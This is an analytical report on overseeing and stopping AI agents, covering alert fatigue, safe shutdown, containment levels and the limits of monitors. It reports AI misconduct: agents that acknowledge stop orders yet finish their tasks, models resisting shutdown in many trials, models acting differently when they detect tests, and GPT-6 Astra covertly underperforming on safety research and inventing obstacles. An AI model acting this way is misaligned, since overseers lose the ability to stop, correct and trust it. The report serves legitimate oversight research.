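Reviewers receive 10,098 alerts a week, of which fewer than one in a hundred is real. At two minutes per alert, reviewing them is full-time work for eight or nine people. Each person gets about 1,200 alerts, including about 12 real ones.

If $p$ is the share of actions that are harmful, $d$ the share of those that the monitor catches and $f$ its false alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

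$$\frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f}.$$

Better detection barely changes this share, because a perfect $d$ would add only one real alert. For half of the alerts to be real, the company would have to reduce $f$ from 1% to about 0.01%. Anthropic published error rates of 0.4% false alarms and 17% misses for its two-stage reviewer, which would produce about 4,080 alerts here, 83 of them real. That reviewer usually sends a blocked action back to the agent, so a person would see far fewer than 4,080 alerts.

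The share of alerts that are real also depends heavily on how common harm is, as in MI9's test. If one in a hundred changes to bank details is fraudulent, half of the monitor's alerts about such changes are real. A company can therefore use its reviewers' time better by sending them mainly alerts about risky kinds of action, if it knows which kinds are risky.

Careless review is also hard to notice because nearly all the flagged actions should be approved. A reviewer who approves all 10,098 without looking is right 99% of the time, and would get a nearly perfect score from a manager who measures only how often reviewers decide correctly.

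### Approval without inspection

A clerk reviewing an agent's payment requests may have to make a phone call to check that the goods have arrived, but can approve the payment with one click. After hundreds of harmless requests, the clerk has little reason to expect the next call to be worth the effort. Anthropic calls the result approval fatigue. It reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97%.

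A careful reviewer would approve nearly everything if nearly everything was safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. A controlled study by Anthropic provides stronger evidence of carelessness. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for coding sessions and, in each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Some of this drop may come from hasty testers reaching high prompt counts more often, but it is also consistent with fading attention.

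In this study, Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the commands. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 it let through, so using both would have raised the share caught to 89.6%. If people reviewing the 10,098 alerts did no better than the testers, they would stop about 13 of the 99 harmful actions. In the earlier calculation of the value of asking about an unusual payment, a reviewer who blocked 13.6% of bad payments and no good ones would raise the average from 2 points to 2.8, while a perfect reviewer would raise it to 8.

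Anthropic published these results to support making its automatic reviewer the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose, and an alert normally includes a reason for suspicion, unlike an ordinary permission prompt. Real reviewers might therefore do better, though probably not well enough for a firm to rely on them to catch everything a monitor flags.

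People seem to engage more with plans than with individual permission requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of permission requests. Rejecting a plan may often just mean asking for changes to a draft, so the two rates don't measure the same thing. Still, the difference supports Baum and colleagues' view that human judgement is more useful before the run than at each step.

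Better explanations won't necessarily stop reviewers from approving an agent's work without inspecting it. Lumbroso (2026) points out in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* that if a check asks only for approval or rejection, a reviewer can complete it without understanding any of the work. Lumbroso cites a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation, whether or not it was correct.

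The proposed remedy is for the agent to record, with every consequential choice, what would have made it choose differently. The invoice agent might write that it paid for 40 chairs because the delivery note lists 40, and that it would have held the payment if the note had listed fewer. An auditor can check the note, or give the agent a copy that lists 30 and see whether it holds the payment. This test can expose a false condition. Lumbroso illustrates the idea mainly with personal projects, without a comparison group, so it is untested as a way to improve review. Someone would also need time to run the tests, at least on a sample.

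### How users change with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's agents. According to Blockchain News, new users gave Claude Code full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

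These trends are compatible because a user who approves every action can refuse one beforehand and has less need to interrupt. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupt more during complex tasks. With experience, users seem to move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. The figures don't show whether they step in at the right moments. Anthropic also cautions that automatic approval may have increased partly because users adjusted the default settings to their preferences, rather than because their trust grew.

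By mid-2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Since August, new sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans have used the automatic reviewer by default, so future approval rates will be a weaker measure of what users choose for themselves.

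Anthropic also compared sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic reviewer. The two groups of users may have been doing different work, so the reviewer may not account for the whole gap. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

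### What developers make public

The less a person watches an agent, the more she depends on the controls in its harness. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, call this the reduced-supervision paradox and ask how much outsiders can learn about those controls. They examined 63 public sources on agent systems: 46 research papers and 17 others, such as technical documentation and engineering notes. They recorded how clearly each source described each control.

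| What the source describes | Clearly | Partly | Unclear or absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools through which the agent acts | 40 | 15 | 8 |
| Records of what it did | 37 | 23 | 3 |
| A check before consequential actions | 6 | 40 | 16 |
| An independent check of the work | 4 | 36 | 22 |
| A way to undo or repair harm | 2 | 38 | 22 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 | 28 | 34 |

Three rows add up to 62 because the control didn't apply to one source. Most sources in the large middle column mention human review or rollback without specifying when the review happens or what the system can undo. The only clear description of how to challenge an action came from general work on contestable AI, not from an agent system. This gap matters to people who never chose to use the agent. For example, a supplier whose record the invoice agent altered may not know that an agent was involved or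 whom to ask for a correction.

One person coded the sources, and the researchers chose sources that gave enough detail to study. Developers may have controls that they don't describe publicly, so the counts don't show how common the controls are in practice. Research papers about what agents can do have little reason to explain how people can appeal. Among the 17 other sources, where such information seems more natural to include, 9 clearly described records, only 1 clearly described a check before consequential actions, and none clearly described a way to repair harm. The sample is small, but a firm choosing an agent would be wise to ask the vendor about these controls.

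Shi and DiFranzo expect more approval requests to make people consent out of habit. Instead, like Tomašev and colleagues, they want checks just before actions that are consequential or hard to reverse. For an agent that books flights, this means showing the exact itinerary, travellers and price before the purchase, because a bare request to proceed leaves out the details the customer needs to judge it.

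### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes systems for screening job applicants. An agent that only pays supplier invoices probably falls outside it. The provider, the company that develops a high-risk system and puts it on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

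- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state.

Article 14 binds providers, while Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use such a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties don't apply yet, because the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since July 2026, postponed them. The National Law Review gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

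The list is better suited to a system that recommends decisions than to an agent that carries them out. A recruiter can disregard a low score for an applicant, but if an agent has already sent the rejection, she can only try to repair the damage. Overriding the output in such cases seems to require holding the action before it takes effect. Baum and colleagues argue that the duty to monitor for unexpected performance should cover patterns across many actions, such as the refusals that fell mostly on students. They think their approach is compatible with Article 14, but whether an agent that fails their requirements also breaks the law depends on the case.

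### Evidence for every action

In *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission forum, Sirkkavaara (2026) argues that organisations can show effective oversight of agents only action by action. Permissions to read, export and delete data may each look harmless in a test, yet an agent that uses them in that order can steal data. Sirkkavaara wants the system to permit each consequential action, deny it or send it to a person, and to record the reason. Each record should contain a digital fingerprint of the one before, so that later changes are detectable.

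The system should also report the uncertainty in each risk score. Suppose the invoice firm has a clerk review any payment whose risk could plausibly exceed 0.5. A payment with a score of 0.4 and a range of 0.35 to 0.45 goes out without review, while one with the same score and a range of 0.15 to 0.85 goes to the clerk.

Sirkkavaara develops an open-source tool for this purpose and so has an interest in the conclusion. Sirkkavaara also treats Article 14 as a duty of deployers, although the article binds providers, and concedes that the Act doesn't prescribe a technical design. The argument is stronger as a point about evidence, because without a record of each action, a firm can describe the limits it set but can't show what the agent did within them.

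In a reply to the post, Remy Wehrung objects that the first question should be why anyone gave the agent all three permissions. He adds that constant supervision could make an agent much less useful, and that regulators don't check every keystroke of every bank employee. Sirkkavaara answers that banks do score every transaction automatically and send only a small fraction to people.

That answer reduces the number of human decisions. If the company with a million actions a week has people review only the thousand riskiest, it needs less than a tenth of the reviewers that 10,098 alerts would require. But the system then decides the other 999,000 actions alone, and any harmful action among them goes ahead unless the system denies it. Detailed records can also expose private data and become a means of watching employees, as Shi and DiFranzo warn. The company can limit these risks by restricting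 who may read the full record and giving a supplier with a complaint only the entries about its own account.

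## Correcting, restricting and stopping a running agent

Suppose the accounts manager finds a suspicious payment on Wednesday and halts the invoice agent at noon, halfway through a batch. The harness stops asking the model for tool calls, but that doesn't end the work:

- One transfer has left the bank but isn't in the ledger.
- The agent has scheduled three payments for Thursday morning, and a timer will restart it at six to read new mail.
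- Its bank login remains valid until Friday evening.
- The sub-agent is still paying foreign-language invoices.

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) argues that stopping is an institutional practice, which involves more than pressing a red button. Anyone may press the button beside an escalator, and doing so is generally safe. A process plant, however, has to shut down in sequence, and stopping one part of a railway affects the rest of the network. Control of AI agents is divided among many parties, so a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. The invoice agent is a small-scale example, because the firm, the software vendor and the bank can each stop only part of its work.

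### What a safe stop needs

The firm needs to define a safe state before the run, because the manager won't have time to work one out at noon on Wednesday. For the invoice agent, it could mean that no transfer is in progress, the ledger shows every completed transfer, and every other invoice is marked unpaid. The EU AI Act also refers to a safe state but, as Perez points out, does not specify what counts as one. If the manager no longer trusts the agent to finish its records, a clerk has to complete them from the bank statement.

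The firm must also revoke the agent's access. It should first cancel the agent's right to send money and the scheduled payments, and keep the records readable until the clerk has reconciled them. Security specialists interviewed in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* recommend giving each agent an identity separate from that of the person who launched it. Otherwise, revoking the agent's access could lock the finance director out too.

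The stop then has to reach every sub-agent. The harness should block new sub-agents before it stops the existing ones, or one may start after the manager has listed those to stop. If another company runs a sub-agent, the firm can cut off the sub-agent's access to the firm's accounts but needs the other company to halt it.

Finally, someone has to check that activity has stopped, using records from the bank and the ledger rather than the agent's own report. The invoice agent takes a step every 2.4 minutes on average, so a minute without one is weak evidence that it has stopped. If the steps come at random times, a running agent would go ten minutes without one only about 1.5% of the time. The check also has to cover scheduled jobs, because even an afternoon without activity wouldn't rule out the timer set for six the next morning.

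Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm and kept 1,213 for analysis. In roughly 80% of those, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical capacity for one, while for informational and economic harms the gap was mostly legal or institutional. The 80% figure is probably too high as an estimate of how often stopping fails, because cases where the system was stopped early enough aren't counted as incidents.

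A stop procedure should also specify when work may resume. Perez notes that current rules on stopping AI almost entirely omit this step. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models after a US export-control order, then restored access in stages after training a classifier to block the weakness the government had cited. If the invoice firm restarts its agent before someone has fixed the ledger and found the fault, the agent could repeat the bad payment.

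### MI9's four levels of containment

Stopping is the most drastic response, and MI9 tries to avoid it. Wang and colleagues propose four levels of containment:

| Level | What changes | What the invoice agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| State-preserving monitoring | More detailed records, and human checks on high-risk decisions | All its normal work, with a person checking large transfers |
| Planning intervention | No new plans or goals until someone has reviewed the agent | Finish the current batch |
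| Tool restriction | Loss of some tools, or read-only versions of them | Read mail and match invoices, but not pay them |
| Execution isolation | A controlled environment with simulated tool results | Go through the motions of paying, without moving money |

Stopping an agent abruptly can itself cause harm, which is the case for restricting it first. If a bank terminates a trading agent between two linked trades, the bank may be left with a risk that the second trade would have offset. Stopping an agent that supervises others leaves them without their supervisor. Termination can also corrupt the agent's state or trigger unexpected recovery behaviour. Wang and colleagues therefore reserve termination for critical violations, and use it only after graded containment has failed to reduce the risk.

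One argument against graded responses is that they give a harmful agent time to act. The invoice agent makes about five payments an hour, each of up to €10,000. If the firm responds to a first alarm only by recording more of the agent's activity, the agent could send about €50,000 in the next hour and reach its weekly limit of €300,000 within six hours. Planning intervention could also allow large losses because it lets the agent finish its current task. If that task is a fraudulent batch with 12 invoices left, the firm could lose another €120,000.

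Graded containment can start above the lowest level. In an example for an investment bank, Wang and colleagues restrict a trading agent as soon as it deals in an unauthorised instrument, and isolate it when a position exceeds 150% of its limit. Their general formula, however, picks the level with the highest probability, given the agent's risk tier, the context and the firm's policy. If monitoring has a probability of 40%, and tool restriction and isolation have 30% each, it picks monitoring, even though the two stricter levels together have 60% and being too lenient may do far more harm than being too strict.

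A better approach is to compare the cost of a pause with the expected loss from letting the agent continue. Suppose the manager sees a 10% chance that the agent is paying a fraudster and needs an hour to find out. The expected loss from letting it continue for that hour is up to €5,000, while holding invoices costs almost nothing, so she should hold them at once. For the trading agent, pausing might be the larger risk.

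*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a framework for military AI agents that also uses graded levels, but one of them permits only reversible actions. This level answers much of the objection, since the agent can continue with harmless work while someone decides whether to shut it down. The paper also proposes an irreversibility budget, in which each tool call has a score between 0 and 1 and the agent pauses for new authorisation once the total reaches a limit. If each transfer scored 0.1 and the limit were 2, the invoice agent would pause after 20 transfers.

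Neither proposal includes evidence on which level to choose. MI9's test on synthetic records measured whether the system blocked violations, not how much harm an agent did under each level. After an hour of simulated transfers in isolation, an agent's memory contains payments that never happened, so the firm can't simply return it to work.

### Corrections that don't change behaviour

An agent can formally accept a correction but fit it into its existing plan, so that its behaviour barely changes. Sahoo calls this correction absorption, and it needn't be deliberate. Suppose the finance director tells the invoice agent to stop paying for goods without proof of delivery. The agent confirms the instruction, but treats a supplier's email as proof and carries on much as before.

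The test is to compare behaviour before and after with what the correction was supposed to achieve:

$$\text{correction impact ratio} = \frac{\text{actual change in behaviour}}{\text{intended change in behaviour}}.$$

If 40% of payments lacked a delivery note before a correction meant to bring that to zero, and 30% lack one afterwards, the correction achieved 10 of the intended 40 points, a ratio of 0.25. Sahoo would require a ratio of at least 0.9 for large corrections and at least 0.6 for moderate ones.

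A firm needs a lot of data to measure this. With 200 payments before and 200 after, chance alone makes any ratio between about 0 and 0.5 plausible. That is enough to conclude that the correction mostly failed, but not to tell whether it had any effect. With 40 payments on each side, roughly a day's work, the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from below zero to almost 0.8. The invoices may also have changed between the two periods. A better test runs the same invoices through two copies of the agent in a test environment and gives the correction to only one. The tester must count the sub-agents' payments too, or the ratio could look perfect while a sub-agent continued the old practice.

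Sahoo illustrates absorption with an invented mission of eight surveillance drones. An adversary plants false data about a target, and the commander tells the drones to disregard it. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere, for a ratio of 0.4. The framework then restricts all the drones to reversible actions, and Sahoo attributes this restriction to the absorbed correction.

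The scenario's numbers don't support this. The framework divides the absorption ratio by a target of 0.6, which gives 0.67, above the alert level of 0.6. The restriction follows from a different score, which measures the gap between the drones' beliefs and the commander's and had dropped to 0.58. The absorption ratio alone would only have led to closer monitoring. A firm that adopts the ratio should therefore set an alert on the raw figure and avoid a low target.

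Sahoo also recommends "control probes", which are inconsequential corrections that look like routine commands. The invoice firm could ask the agent to file Wednesday's confirmations in a different folder and check whether it does. Probes take little effort and can reveal a problem before it matters, but an agent that changes folders on request may still resist a correction that conflicts with its main task. In the drone scenario, the commander solves the problem by resetting the beliefs that came from the false data and having the drone rebuild them from trusted sources, rather than by repeating the order. Similarly, if the invoice agent keeps paying a fraudster because the ledger contains the wrong bank details, correcting the ledger will probably work better than giving another instruction.

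### Whether agents stop when told to

A stop instruction is the simplest correction to test because the agent should do nothing further. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) gave agents a harmless task, a read-only health check of a server, and told them to stop after their first or second command. The instruction appeared either in a command's output or as a message in the conversation. Agents given no stop instruction completed the check, so they didn't normally stop early. A later test used a mock task and six models from four developers.

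| Task | Where the instruction appeared | Models | Agents that stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server check | Command output | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 0 of 20 |
| Server check | Conversation | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 0 of 20 |
| Server check | Command output | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 of 20 |
| Mock task | Tool result | Six models | 28 of 120 |

The two OpenAI models ran about 2.5 more commands on average, essentially the rest of the task. None of the agents mentioned the instruction when it was in the command output. When it was in the conversation, all 20 acknowledged it but still finished the task. This is close to correction absorption in a real test, since the agents acknowledged the instruction without changing their behaviour.

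In the mock task, Gemini accounted for 20 of the 28 stops, and none of the other five models stopped more than 5 times out of 20. Those five included Claude Sonnet 5, but most of the models tested are old by late-2026 standards and the samples are small, so the rates are weak evidence about current flagship models. Still, the results show that a firm can't assume one model will stop because another did.

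An agent may also be right to ignore a stop instruction in a command's output, as it is under OpenAI's Model Spec, because obeying any such text would let a malicious server interrupt its work. This doesn't excuse the agents that acknowledged the message in the conversation and carried on. The firm should therefore send stop instructions through a channel the agent recognises as its principal's.

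Munirathinam also had the harness look for the stop signal and end the run as soon as it appeared. This stopped all 120 agents, compared with 23% for the request alone. This result follows from the design, because the model gets no further turn. It confirms that the software worked with six models, but does not measure their willingness to stop.

Clearer instructions help some models stop when they should. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents halt a multi-stage analysis when a prerequisite has failed. Nobody orders them to stop, so it measures self-restraint rather than obedience. In one version, the agents are told that a justified stop counts as completing the task and that continuing wrongly earns no credit. Across 97 tasks, these instructions raised GPT-6 Astra's rate of correct stops from 23% to 79%, but lowered its rate of correct continuations from 82% to 67%. DeepSeek V4 Pro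 stayed at 23% correct stops, and 12 of the 13 agents remained below 50%.

A preregistered replication ran 32 paired tasks under five conditions, with Astra and DeepSeek making three attempts at each. Permission to stop raised the number of matched decisions that Astra got right from 2.3 to 10.0 out of 16. A paraphrase of that permission had nearly the same effect, so the result doesn't depend on one specific wording.

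Whether this is an improvement depends on how often the agent should stop. With Astra's rates, the clearer instructions increase the number of correct decisions only if stopping is right in more than about 21% of cases. If it is right in 5%, they are worth using when a wrong continuation does at least five times as much harm as a needless stop. That may well be true of a bank transfer, but not of sorting mail. Permission to stop may have less of a downside elsewhere. Bonagiri and colleagues (2025) found that an explicit instruction to quit when unsure made agents safer on ToolEmu while barely reducing their helpfulness.

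### Self-preservation or conflicting instructions

According to Munirathinam, Schlatter and colleagues (2025) ran more than 100,000 trials in which models learned partway through a task that their environment would shut down before they could finish. Several models interfered with the shutdown, in up to 97% of trials, even when explicitly told to allow it.

One interpretation of a model that resists shutdown is self-preservation. Another is that it received conflicting instructions, to finish the task and to accept a stop, without being told which takes priority. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown makes a simple misunderstanding less likely, but it doesn't resolve the conflict unless it also gives stopping priority.

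Munirathinam's results fit the second interpretation better. The stop instruction asked the agent to issue no more commands, report what it had done and return control. That hardly threatens the model's existence, yet the OpenAI models still finished the task. On DMAIC-Bench, agents continued after prerequisites failed, with no threat of shutdown. A strong tendency to complete tasks would explain both results.

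But conflicting instructions can't be the whole explanation either. The clearer version of the DMAIC-Bench instructions removed much of the conflict by counting a justified stop as success, and most agents still continued when they shouldn't have. Some may not have recognised that the prerequisite had failed, which is a lack of ability rather than a motive. An agent may also resist a stop only because stopping would make it miss its goal, a possibility from the theory of shutdown incentives that falls between the two interpretations.

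An experiment could separate these explanations better than a raw rate of non-compliance. The tester would tell some agents that another agent will finish the task after they stop, and others that nobody will. If agents resist stopping only to get the task finished, those in the first group should stop more readily. A second comparison would keep the task and whether it gets finished the same, but make the stop either temporary or permanent. A difference there would be evidence of self-preservation. In both comparisons, the instructions would state that a stop takes priority.

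The remedy for an agent that doesn't stop when told to depends on the cause. Clearer priorities can resolve a conflict between instructions but may do little about a goal of staying active. The cause matters less to an accounts manager who has to stop a payment now, because she needs a harness that works in either case.

### The stand-down drill

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a shutdown test before agents get access to real systems. In this stand-down drill, an organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they have ceased all activity and can no longer reach any systems. The article says organisations must test agents as a team, because tests of single agents can miss coordination between them. Its example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately acted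 together.

The invoice firm could run the drill with copies of its agent and sub-agents, connected to test accounts. It should give the order to stop at an awkward moment, such as just after a transfer, then measure the time until the last action, try every credential, look for scheduled jobs and check whether the ledger matches the bank's record. The firm should run the drill once with only an instruction and once with the harness enforcing the stop, because only the first run tests whether the agents will stop when told to.

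Even after 30 drills without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as about 10%. The firm should repeat the drill after changing the model, the harness or the way the agents share work, because the earlier results apply to a different system.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven contain binding requirements on stopping AI systems. A bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would add one for the largest AI companies. It would cover systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

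The Department of Homeland Security would have to issue rules within 90 days of enactment requiring each company to be able to stop its model from running, cut off users, suspend risky accounts and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider graded measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one capability or moving dependent operations to a backup. Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident, which includes interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitor, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage.

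After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied. The department would verify this by audit, inspection or similar means. An appeal wouldn't suspend the order, and defying the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

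The duty to verify matches the last step of a safe stop, but the bill contains little about the organisations that use a model. If the government shut down the model behind the invoice agent, the agent would stop choosing actions, but Thursday's scheduled payments would still go out and the unrecorded transfer would still be missing from the ledger. The bill's provisions for notice and backup systems could help the firm prepare, but the firm would still need its own procedure. The bill also has no rule for when a system may resume. The AI INSIGHT Act, another House bill, deals more directly with running agents. Its sponsor says the act would help federal civilian agencies see which agents are on their networks, limit the agents' access and shut them off, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

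Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The bill may not cover a similar attack. It excludes incidents during "structured testing" and applies only to systems that companies offer to others, whereas the Hugging Face attack began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January, after which it would have to be reintroduced.

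## Whether monitoring can secure corrigibility

A harness can end an agent's run even if the agent would not have stopped by itself. A firm might therefore hope that good monitoring makes corrigibility unnecessary, or that a long record of good behaviour will eventually prove its agent corrigible. There are serious arguments against both hopes, but they are stronger against the second.

### What a clean record establishes

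Corrigibility concerns what an agent would do if someone tried to correct it. Because a monitor records only what the agent did, only runs that include a stop or a correction count as evidence. Suppose the invoice firm has 3,000 such runs and the agent complied in all of them. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^{3000}$, which drops to 5% when $p$ is about 0.1%. At 95% confidence, the record can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 0.1%, which would produce about 1,000 failures in a million such runs.

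The upper limit on the failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of clean runs, so the firm would need three million clean runs to lower it to one in a million. A finance director who gives two stop orders a week would need almost 29 years to collect even 3,000. If the monitor notices only half of all failures, the limit after 3,000 runs without an alarm rises to 0.2%.

The calculation also assumes that future runs resemble the recorded ones. Suppose the agent resists a stop only when it would leave a very large batch unfinished, and none of the 3,000 runs involved a large batch. The record then gives no limit for the end of the year, when every batch is large. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* describes two versions of this problem that are harder to fix with more varied tests. In the "Lance Armstrong problem", named after the cyclist who concealed his drug use, an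 AI system has learned to hide bad behaviour rather than avoid it. In the "King Lear problem", it behaves well while people have power over it, and nobody knows how it will behave once it has power over them.

Real models do behave differently in tests. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers tested whether six models respected warnings and compared the results with similar situations in real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being evaluated, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

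The models' beliefs about what the test measured seem to have mattered more than whether they noticed the test. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that they should respect warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought they should resist planted instructions. The researchers matched test cases to real ones only approximately, and six models is a small sample. In this study, testing made the models look worse than they were, but a model that correctly guesses that a test is about obedience could look better than it is. The problem is probably growing, since OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra (quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

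A tester can also search for failures instead of waiting for them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists adversarial auditing alongside fixed tests and monitoring. According to Infobae, these audits use agents with a large computing budget to look for situations in which a model misbehaves. Such a search can find a failure that 3,000 ordinary runs would miss, and a single clear case of resistance shows that an agent isn't corrigible. But if the search finds nothing, we can't infer a failure rate for ordinary use, because the auditor chose the situations for their difficulty.

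### What a halting monitor can enforce

More data would not remove every limit on monitoring. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out in 2000 which rules a monitor can enforce if it sees only the steps of a run and can only halt the run before a forbidden step. Such a rule must meet three requirements:

- It judges each run on its own, without reference to other runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair the breach.
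- Every breach shows after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call a rule like this a safety property: it requires that some definite bad thing never happens, such as a payment to a supplier outside the ledger. A rule that every supplier eventually gets paid is not a safety property.

The requirement to judge each run on its own causes the most trouble for corrigibility. Schneider illustrates the problem with information leaks. Whether a program's output reveals a secret depends partly on what the output would have been if the secret had been different, and a single run can't show that. The same problem arises with incentives. If the invoice agent sends the finance director a reassuring report on Wednesday, it may be informing her or trying to avert a stop. The log is identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing whether the agent would have sent the same report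 if she had no power to stop it.

Soares and colleagues' five conditions from 2015 and Nayebi's definition for many rounds can be sorted by this result:

| Condition | What a breach looks like | Can a halting monitor enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when told to | Any action after the deadline | Yes |
| Never disable, hide or press the switch | A specific action | Yes, if the rule covers every such action |
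| Have no reason to prevent or cause a stop | Nothing that one run must show | No |
| Never increase the expected loss of control compared with doing nothing | A difference from a run that didn't happen | Only if someone has assigned each action a fixed risk |
| Create only sub-agents that also stop | Any sub-agent action after the deadline | Yes for their actions, if the monitor covers all of them, but not for their incentives |
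| Otherwise pursue the task | No definite point, since the agent may still finish | No |

Nayebi makes part of the problem easier by replacing conditions on an agent's incentives with prohibitions on its actions. A monitor can check whether the agent obeys those prohibitions, but an agent that would disable its off switch if it could will pass the check until it finds a way to do so.

A deadline turns obedience into a rule that a monitor can check, but whether the monitor can enforce it depends on what the agent has to do before the deadline. If the rule is that no transfer may go out more than 60 seconds after a stop order, the harness can enforce it by blocking all transfers from then on. If the rule is that the agent must bring the ledger up to date within ten minutes, halting the agent just leaves the ledger out of date. Schneider makes the same point about a rule that limits how many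 seconds anyone may wait for a resource. A breach occurs at a definite moment, but a monitor can't prevent it by halting the program, because time keeps passing. The invoice firm would need a monitor or a clerk able to finish the ledger entries without the agent.

A fault can be nearly invisible in individual runs. OpenAI researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra sometimes abandoned working solutions or reported obstacles that didn't exist when it worked on safety research. In most of these sessions, its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misaligned. thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes the test that OpenAI then built from matched coding tasks. Astra met about 10% of the hidden criteria when the task was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as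 capabilities work. A monitor that reads one session at a time cannot make this comparison. OpenAI has no evidence that the underperformance was strategic.

A tester can compare runs outside the monitor, for example by giving two copies of the invoice agent the same week of work and telling only one that the director might stop it on Wednesday. If only that copy writes reassuring reports, the firm has evidence of an incentive to avert the stop. Schneider's result concerns monitors that can only watch and halt, so it doesn't apply to this kind of experiment. The experiment is still subject to the statistical limit and to the problem that models recognise tests.

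A firm can also enforce a stricter rule than the one it wants. It can't forbid the agent from having a motive to mislead the director, but it can require every report to use a fixed form that the ledger software fills in. This removes one means of misleading her but leaves any motive in place. Schneider notes that a stricter rule may also forbid acceptable runs and, in the extreme case, forbid everything. The rule must also cover every way the agent could send messages, including any that its designers may have overlooked.

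### Why no checker works for every agent

A disposition that a monitor can't observe might be provable for some agents by analysing them in advance, but Nayebi shows that no procedure can do this for every agent. The proof uses the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given computer program will ever finish. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure solves it for all programs.

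No checker can take any agent and its surroundings and always answer correctly whether the agent would ever violate corrigibility. If one existed, someone could take any program and build an agent that only runs the program and, if it finishes, disables its own off-switch. This agent violates corrigibility exactly when the program finishes, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Letting the checker consult a more powerful overseer doesn't help in general. Nayebi extends the proof to agents that can consult the same overseer, and applies it to existing proposals in which AI systems help people judge other AI systems.

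The proof rules out a checker that is right about every agent, but most firms don't need one. The invoice firm has one agent, whose harness offers five tools. If none of the tools can change the director's login, engineers can establish that the agent can't lock her out through the harness by inspecting the harness, without predicting what the model will do. Nayebi lists restricting agents as one way around the theorem but considers it unlikely in practice. That is probably right for an agent that can write and run any program, but too pessimistic for agents that do one narrow job. A checker can also answer "don't know" in hard cases, and a firm can refuse to use the agents it can't classify.

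The theorem doesn't rule out a monitor that halts a run either. The harness can stop the agent in the proof by waiting and blocking any attempt to disable the switch, without predicting whether the agent's program will finish. Recognising a violation as it happens can be easy even when it is impossible to predict whether one will ever occur. The firm still needs a harness that holds the action and a rule that recognises it, and the agent's incentives remain as uncertain as before.

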